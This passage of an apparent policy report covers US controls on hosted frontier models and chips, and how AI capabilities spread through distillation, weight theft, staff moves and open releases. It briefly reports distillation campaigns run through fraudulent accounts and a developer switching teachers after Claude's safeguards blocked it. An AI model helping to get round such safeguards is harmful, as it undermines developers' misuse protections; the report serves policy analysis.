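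Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Who chooses the first users

A government can influence access without requiring a licence. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government before launch. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners, and it had told officials who they were. It called this a "short-term step" and expected to release the models more widely in the following weeks.

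Mayer Brown's description of the announcement doesn't name the company, but it was evidently OpenAI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. "Restrictions" may be too strong a word for a request that OpenAI agreed to, though the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

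Three weeks later the arrangement looked more permanent. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. The White House said participation was voluntary.

Both descriptions could be true. The June executive order does not require developers to submit a list, and a developer could legally refuse. But Commerce had shown that it could stop a company from selling its best product by sending a letter that took effect immediately. A developer that expects such a letter if it refuses will probably cooperate, even if a court would eventually strike the letter down.

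Government selection affects who gets access first as well as how long outsiders wait. The 30 days of early government access would delay a model's release by at most a month, and only if the developer would otherwise have released it sooner. The choice of partners may matter more. Anthropic's own list already included organisations abroad, but the first group the government approved for Mythos 5 consisted of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A foreign power company with the same vulnerable software had to wait longer, for reasons unrelated to how well it could protect the model.

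There are reasonable arguments for involving officials, who may know of threats to particular companies that a developer doesn't, and who are responsible for national security in a way that a private company isn't. But a developer that chooses its users badly can lose customers to a competitor. If a government approves every developer's list of users, a company it rejects can't get access by switching to another developer.

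### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

In the early 2020s, as the United States tightened its chip controls on China, several Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of advanced AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Some chips were probably also smuggled onwards, though renting made that less necessary.

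An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. The sender of the chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS adds up the computing power that all such companies receive from one data centre, or from several that work as a single system. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS will review licence applications case by case, so a licence is possible.

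The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that BIS uses. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A company that stays under the threshold can still train a modest model or run an existing one for customers, but it can't come close to the largest training runs. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly five months on 750 chips of similar speed. Grok 4's would take roughly 50 years on the same chips if they worked at 40% of their maximum speed.

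A company could in principle rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. This could help with experiments, which are easier to divide, but not much with a single large training run, which needs the chips to work together. However, other restricted customers at the same centre would count towards its limit, and chip suppliers have to check who owns the centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign.

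The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts using them for restricted customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

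The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month.

This approach has a firmer legal starting point than the June letter because BIS already controls the chips as physical items, and attaching conditions to their use is an established method. Its reach is more doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations, and questions whether BIS can regulate that service when the provider is foreign. The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. BIS says existing rules, some dating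 from 2023, already covered some of these rentals, for example when a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre. Companies that believed such rentals were lawful may dispute this.

The rule could also affect hosted models indirectly. WilmerHale notes that the rule applies when a data centre rents computing power to a permitted customer who then trains or provides AI models for a restricted company. A Singaporean company that runs a model for large Chinese customers might need to consider the rule, even though nobody in China rents chips or receives the model's weights.

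The United States has also loosened some of its controls on chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. Ten months later, the government restricted the renting of advanced chips elsewhere.

### Do the controls work?

The case for denying access is that some capabilities could do serious harm if misused, and a government cannot recall them once they have spread. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls but acknowledge that a model like Mythos, if its safeguards failed, could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. Denying access for even a few months would help by giving defenders time to fix weaknesses.

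A ban on hosted use delays a hostile user until the government lifts the ban or the user finds a close substitute, whichever comes first. According to Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass, the delay was zero because other available models could already do the same things. The delay could be many months for the full abilities of Mythos 5, judging by Anthropic's forecast of how soon rivals would match the earlier Mythos Preview.

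Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when to impose a control. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials consider how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, they restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. He thinks officials will be drawn to the capability-based approach because testing one model is easier than surveying everything an adversary might use. It is also much broader, because nearly every frontier model can do something sensitive. Under the incremental-risk approach, it may be too late to contain a model by the time officials can prove that it adds something new.

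Opponents of controls on software usually cite the history of encryption. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and generally limited exported software to weak versions. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. The restrictions covered software on a disk but not printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version's source code from paper and rebuilt the program. American companies complained that they could not export products like those their foreign competitors were selling. The computer scientist Daniel Bernstein argued in court that source code was protected speech. A trial judge and an appeals panel ruled in his favor, but the appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened most of the controls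 in 2000.

Hoefer draws a different lesson, that the period established the government's power to control intangible code. The two lessons are compatible, because a government may have the legal power to restrict software and still be unable to stop people from copying it.

Model weights are harder to store and run than the encryption program PGP was, but in both cases a licence requirement has no effect on copies already abroad.

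The developer of a hosted model can switch it off, which nobody could do with PGP. On 12 June Anthropic ended access to two models worldwide within hours. This ability to end access weakens the argument for acting before officials are sure a model is dangerous. A government that waits can still cut off further use if a hosted model proves dangerous, but it can't undo an attack that has already happened or take back answers that a rival has collected for distillation.

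Switching a model off for everyone is much easier than switching it off only for foreigners. The R Street Institute notes that users can disguise their location, and that nothing in the June directive stopped an American from putting a foreigner's question to the model and passing on the answer. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, argues that Anthropic could have kept the models running for Americans if it had collected its users' nationality. That is probably true, and it would have made the shutdown much less disruptive. But the ban would have been weaker, because foreigners could still have got answers through Americans.

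A shutdown also hurts the country that orders it. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite estimates that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Not all of them are foreign nationals, but a ban that covers employees could keep many engineers from working with their company's best model. The government seems to have recognised the problem, since it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement after two weeks. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck notes that customers may also be slower to rely on a hosted model that can suddenly become unavailable.

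Governments have more experience with chip controls, but the results are hard to interpret. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of restrictions failed, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed and Chinese developers learned to manage with less. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, and Chinese companies could rent some of the chips they were unable to buy. In the earlier model of the lag, with algorithms improving 3x a year, a control that tripled a follower's computing costs would add about nine months if its budget were flat, or six months if the budget grew 2.4x a year. The delay would keep growing only if the cost disadvantage did. Other changes, such as rising Chinese budgets or faster copying of American methods, could easily hide a one-off delay of that size.

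After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its developers from buying it to build demand for domestic chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. If China is willing to use worse chips for a time to become self-sufficient, American controls may delay Chinese developers less than they seem to, because some of the delay would have happened anyway.

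A government can shut off a model only if the model's developer or host has to obey it. The day after Anthropic's shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run without the US government's permission.

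## How capabilities spread despite secrecy

Open-weight releases such as Z.ai's are only one way for capabilities to reach outsiders. Rivals can also rediscover a method, piece it together from other companies' publications, hire people who know it, steal a model's weights or train on a model's answers. Premise 4 of the case for slower diffusion is that these channels do not make up for the barriers. Depending on the channel, outsiders may get weights, methods or only some of a model's behaviour.

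### Knowing that a result is possible

A developer that announces a new capability tells its rivals that some approach to it works, even if it explains nothing else. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally plausible ideas, only one of which works, and each costs the same to test. On average, it will have to test five or six to find the right one. If an announcement reveals which idea worked, the laboratory only has to test that one. Real announcements are usually vaguer, but experiments take up most of a developer's research compute, so even a hint can save a lot of money.

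GPT-3 gave rivals such a hint. Cottier estimated that it came out about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (90% confidence interval: 5 to 17 months), probably because OpenAI was willing to pay for more compute than anyone else. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months (interval: 1 to 18 months). He could not tell how much of the speedup came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from the excitement afterwards. DeepMind had already started building larger models, and one of its researchers told him that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

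Rediscovery transfers no weights, code or data. The company catching up has to pay for its own experiments and training run, so rediscovery mainly helps companies that are already well funded.

A developer could stop a capability from spreading this way by hiding that it exists, but then it couldn't sell it. Interest in GPT-3 rose most when people with access to the hosted model posted demonstrations on Twitter, some time after the paper came out. A developer that stays silent also risks losing the credit. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for months, and a senior employee later said the company had been nervous that someone else would publish first.

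Staged release also lets competitors learn what is possible. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it announced that the model could find flaws that people had missed for decades, so every competitor then knew that this was achievable.

### Diffusion cascades

A competitor may know that a result is possible but lack some of what it needs to reproduce it. Other developers often then make partial progress and publish some of it, each for its own reasons, until the published pieces cover most of what the first developer withheld. Cottier called this process a "diffusion cascade".

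One obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was that OpenAI neither released nor explained the software that divides a training run among thousands of chips. Researchers at Nvidia had to work out their own solution, which they published in 2021 as part of a code library called Megatron-LM. Meta then used the library for OPT-175B, BigScience for BLOOM, EleutherAI for its smaller GPT-NeoX-20B, and AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model in GPT-3's class. An EleutherAI developer found Megatron-LM and a similar Microsoft tool frustrating to work with, but was glad to have them.

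Some outsiders also found sponsors to cover their computing. CoreWeave, then a new cloud company, gave EleutherAI free use of its chips because it wanted to test them. French research agencies provided €3 million to train BLOOM on a public supercomputer. Cottier thought sponsorship was less likely to produce a rival at the frontier, since the recipients start with so little.

A cascade transfers methods and tools, but the recipient still has to find the compute. The leader can slow a cascade by hiding its software, datasets and data-centre designs as well as the model, but it can't stop others from publishing. To stop the cascade, companies and universities in several countries would have to agree to keep their methods secret, and many of them benefit from publishing. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies know how to train large models.

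A cascade can also end abruptly. Until May 2022, most organisations that had the weights of a model like GPT-3 had built their own through incremental research. Then Meta finished OPT-175B and offered the weights to eligible researchers who filled in a form, so they no longer had to build such a model themselves.

### Employees who change jobs

A rival can acquire unwritten knowledge of how to train models by hiring someone who has trained them. The salary can be very high, but the hire is legal as long as the new employee brings no confidential material. Two recent American cases concern this condition.

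Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential files to a personal account. He copied more than 1,000 files, according to a 2025 indictment. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists files on Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. These files cover how to build the machines that train models, and the list includes no model weights.

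In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company called Zhisuan in China. One of its documents said that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and then adapt it to Chinese conditions, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government.

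Ding's theft convictions stood. Each carried a maximum of ten years, according to the US Department of Justice, but on 1 September he received a total sentence of 12 months less one day. The judge considered the usual range of zero to six months too lenient. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

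In the other case, xAI sued the hiring company, OpenAI, in September 2025, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

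xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, and did not allow xAI to amend it again. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential. Asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised her reasoning. Li himself may still be in trouble. In February Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, described a separate FBI case over whether he stole trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit.

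Trade-secret law therefore does much more to deter people from taking files than from taking their experience to a competitor. An engineer who remembers which experiments failed leaves no record like the one Ding left with every upload. Developers can pay employees to stay or limit how much each of them knows, though this second approach slows research.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model. The theft may be cheap or extremely expensive, depending on the developer's defences.

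Very little about such thefts is public. When Cottier asked security specialists for examples in 2022, the only one he got was an exercise in which a Microsoft team used phishing to steal a model. The best-known losses since then have been leaks by people who already had the weights. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model.

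This doesn't show that theft is rare. A state that steals a frontier model would gain most by using it quietly, and a company that discovers the theft has little reason to publicise it. But a secret theft spreads the model much less than a leak, because it adds one holder instead of making the weights available to everyone.

Only better security can close this channel. It could also prevent some leaks, but a developer that sends its weights to partners depends on their security as well as its own.

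### Distillation

In distillation, a model called the student learns from answers supplied by another model, called the teacher. A good answer from a strong model is more useful for training than most web pages because it is a complete solution to the kind of problem the student is meant to learn. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

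In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train a medium-sized model. It trained an Alibaba model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and trained another model of the same size on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. The first model solved 47% of problems from an American mathematics competition and the second solved 73%, still short of R1's 80%. At least for a model of this size, training on examples from a stronger model worked much better than trial and error.

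A student model learns only from the teacher model's answers to questions the student's developer thought to ask, and it learns less when the teacher's full reasoning is hidden, as with o1. The student gets the teacher's behaviour but not the teacher's weights, and the student's developer does not find out how to train a better teacher. That developer also needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

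Distillation also does not replace the main training run. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The largest publicly alleged distillation campaign involved 151 million exchanges with a model. If each exchange provided 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be about 1% of DeepSeek-V3's training data. Distillation therefore mostly saves work in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write code and use software tools.

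### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, soon after R1 came out. Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security, and White House adviser David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence". OpenAI did not explain its accusation in detail (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*). It repeated the accusation to Congress in February 2026, claiming that DeepSeek and others were trying to "free-ride" on its investments (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026)).

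During peer review of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied the central claim that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They said the web pages in its earlier training data probably contained some text from such models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be certain, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method worked without copied reasoning. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, testified to Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve R1. That is consistent with both the claim and the denial, since external data need not come from OpenAI.

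Anthropic has made much more specific accusations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, it accused seven Chinese developers of further campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The table gives Anthropic's own counts of exchanges.

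| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused, no count |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
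| SenseTime | Not accused | Accused, no count |

Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. If so, tests of those companies' hosted services, unlike tests of the downloaded weights, might partly have measured Claude.

Three American security agencies supported the general accusation on 8 September. They accused six named companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

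DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February accusations. China's commerce ministry answered the agencies the next day. It called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic says the same, but that point does not address the alleged fake accounts or Anthropic's ban on commercial use of Claude in China.

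Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in Anthropic's account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls. It argues that those companies' fast progress is wrongly taken as a sign that the controls have failed.

Even if the counts are accurate, they do not measure how much the students learned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but does not say how large the gain was. A convincing test would train two copies of a frontier-sized model, one with the teacher's answers and one without. Epoch AI guesses, with low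 confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold, which is probably as good an estimate as any. If that is right, distillation explains a good part of why Chinese developers are so close behind, but they would still be competitive without it.

Developers have found it hard to close this channel while selling access to the public. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that supplies American models to Chinese professors, students and programmers, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Distillers are therefore only one group of customers in a profitable business, which Uren expects to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He thinks penalties for particular companies might deter them more, but doubts the US government would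 risk its trade relationship with China to impose them.

Countermeasures can also affect ordinary users. Anthropic added code to its programming tool, Claude Code, to detect whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI lab. After a developer discovered this, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, and Anthropic said it would remove the detection code, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

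### Why Chinese developers give models away

Distillation would matter much less to the general public if the models trained this way stayed private. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have all published weights, so anyone with enough hardware to run their models can use whatever those models learned, from Claude or otherwise. Recipients don't pay for training, and they often get a technical paper that helps capabilities spread further.

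These companies mostly trail the American leaders, so they give up little income by publishing, and they gain customers they could not otherwise reach. A European bank that would not send its documents to a server in China might still run a Chinese model on its own machines. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Chinese models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic because they are cheaper and customers can host and customise them.

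The companies' other motives probably differ. Alibaba has a large cloud business, which can earn money when customers run its free models there. Moonshot and Z.ai are younger and need to become known abroad, and Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of $10 billion in February. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has depended less on selling access to its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that publishing helps attract talented people.

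Companies with these motives can still stop publishing their best models. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept its most capable model closed for the first time. Because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs, *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* concludes that Alibaba was following a company strategy, not a government order. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also keeps its top models closed.

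### Whether Beijing will restrict releases

The Chinese government may limit foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. In July 2026 the commerce ministry was discussing such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both open and closed models. The sources said any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

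President Xi Jinping supported both sides later that month, calling for openness and sharing in AI but also for "security and controllability". In mid-August Webster judged that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them, and open releases were continuing.

The decision matters well beyond China because Chinese developers supply nearly all up-to-date open-weight language models. A ban could cut off most future releases at once, unless Meta or another developer replaced them. It would not affect models people have already downloaded. China would also give up much of the foreign influence its developers have gained, so it seems more likely to restrict only the most dangerous models than to impose a general ban.

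### Which channels need hosted access

Staged release and the June 2026 directive both restricted the use of hosted models. Their effect on the spread of capabilities depends on how much each channel relies on using those models. The table starts with the most reliant channel.

| Channel | Reliance on hosted access | Likely effect of a staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation of closed models | High, since the student needs the answers | Delays it, or limits it to weaker teachers |
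| Open-weight release by rivals | Indirect, to the extent that rivals distil | Later or weaker releases |
| Rediscovery | Low, since an announcement is enough | Fewer public demonstrations |
| Diffusion cascades | Very low | Almost none |
| Staff moves | None | None |
| Theft of weights | None | More reason to steal |

Anthropic's reports offer some support for the top row. The company said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it had made generally available. This evidence is limited because Anthropic can only report the attempts it detects and, according to one unconfirmed account from June, a group linked to China gained access to Mythos.

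The earlier model of the lag suggests how long a restriction on access would have to last to delay a follower. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, growing 2.4x a year, needs about 12 months to catch up alone, or about 6 if distillation cuts the compute gap to a third of its size. It can't start to distil until access opens, and its training run then takes perhaps three months. A restriction of up to three months causes no delay, because the follower could not have afforded the run any sooner. After a six-month restriction, it catches up in month 9 instead of month 6. Restrictions beyond nine months add no further delay, because the follower would have caught up by month 12 without distillation.

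These figures assume that no other company offers an equally good teacher model in the meantime. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and the leading model of another American developer. If one company restricts its models, distillers may therefore just switch to a competitor's.

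## How far outsiders have lagged, from GPT-3 to 2026

The lag for outsiders is the time between the first model reaching some level of capability and an equally good model becoming available to a particular group. Measuring it doesn't require knowing how the capability spread. The lag depends heavily on what counts as equally good and on which group is waiting. For GPT-3, the best-documented early case, it ranges from seven months to more than two years.

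### The wait for another GPT-3

Cottier spent about 500 hours on his 2022 research for Rethink Priorities and consulted about 30 experts. He looked for every language model like GPT-3 published by 1 September 2022, and found 13. A model qualified if its developer had used at least 10^23 FLOP (about a third of GPT-3's training compute) to train it to predict text, and if it used its whole network for every word. He studied nine models closely: GPT-3, six others that met the definition, and two weaker ones that were interesting for other reasons.

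This method misses any model whose developer did not disclose it, and it probably finds successes more easily than failures. Many of the figures are guesses that could be several times too high or too low. The cases are old, but nobody has studied the spread of a later model in the same detail.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its paper, but outsiders didn't hear about it for another year. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and thought it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. While Gopher was still secret, the Korean company Naver became the first to announce a GPT-3-like model, a year after OpenAI.

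Anyone who wanted the weights of such a model waited longer. In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 came out, Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers, who had to apply for access. Across 14 benchmarks (standard tests), it was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average, just close enough to meet Cottier's standard for an equally good model. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90% confident that the public could not immediately download any model that was uncontroversially better.

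Meta's replication was much cheaper than the original. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

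The final run became about seven times cheaper even though Meta used more operations than OpenAI (4.3 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 3.1 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI). Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. The size of the drop is uncertain. Cottier's later amortised estimates show a threefold drop, from about $2 million to about $700,000.

### Was compute the barrier?

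Cottier ranked access to compute as the main barrier to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries for a typical project (90% confidence interval: 64% to 98%). This figure probably understates the importance of people, because it counts their pay only while they work on the project and leaves out how hard they are to hire. In the later estimates of full development costs, which include employees' shares in the company, staff account for 29% to 49% of the total.

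Money and skill could also partly replace each other. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute. With $10 million, a team could afford failed runs and inefficient training, so about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

Methods and data were smaller obstacles, partly because developers disclosed so much about their models. In all of Rethink Priorities' case studies, the developer published the model's design, its settings and details of the training process. Followers today can't count on such disclosure, and the GPT-3 cases provide little evidence of how much secrecy would have delayed GPT-3's followers.

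A lack of compute also doesn't explain why the richest companies took so long. Much of the delay came from their not yet realising how useful large language models would be. Meta needed 78 days to produce OPT-175B and about four months to publish it, so it must have started well over a year after GPT-3 came out. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, while DeepMind, which was already more interested in such models, took seven months.

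This makes the 23 months a poor baseline for judging whether rising costs have slowed diffusion. Since ChatGPT, no large developer has needed convincing that language models matter, so we should expect shorter lags after 2022 even if cost and secrecy had not changed.

### Epoch AI's four months

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. They counted the time since then as that day's lag.

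"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter version works. Moonshot released it with open weights on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. By 28 May the lag had grown to over six months because no better open model had appeared.

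Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months may not mean much, since the newer estimate covers only five months and a few leading models.

Both figures measure how old closed models were when open ones matched them, but the wait for an open equivalent of today's best closed model may be longer. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The best open score rose by about 5 points in the four and a half months from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.6. At that pace, open models would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

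### Other ways of counting

Other general measures give similar lags for 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on this index in June, matching a GPT-5.4 model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the closed models that began each one. In the first era, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek matched o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. In the third, the era of models that carry out long tasks, open models matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after six.

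Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence for this, especially as they chose different benchmarks for each, partly by taste. The drop from 8.5 months to six is also much less than a halving. Their method measures only how long the first lead of each era lasted, even though the leaders kept releasing better models.

The choice of test matters even more for individual models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Epoch's three-month average covers the same period, but an average can hide one long wait if open models were much closer at other times. The two sources also define catching up differently.

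### Cyberattacks

A general index could hide a longer lag in the capabilities that governments worry about most, such as cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cyber lag in mid-2026 at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suit a technically able novice, while a few would usually require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

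The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", copies a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyberattacks. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

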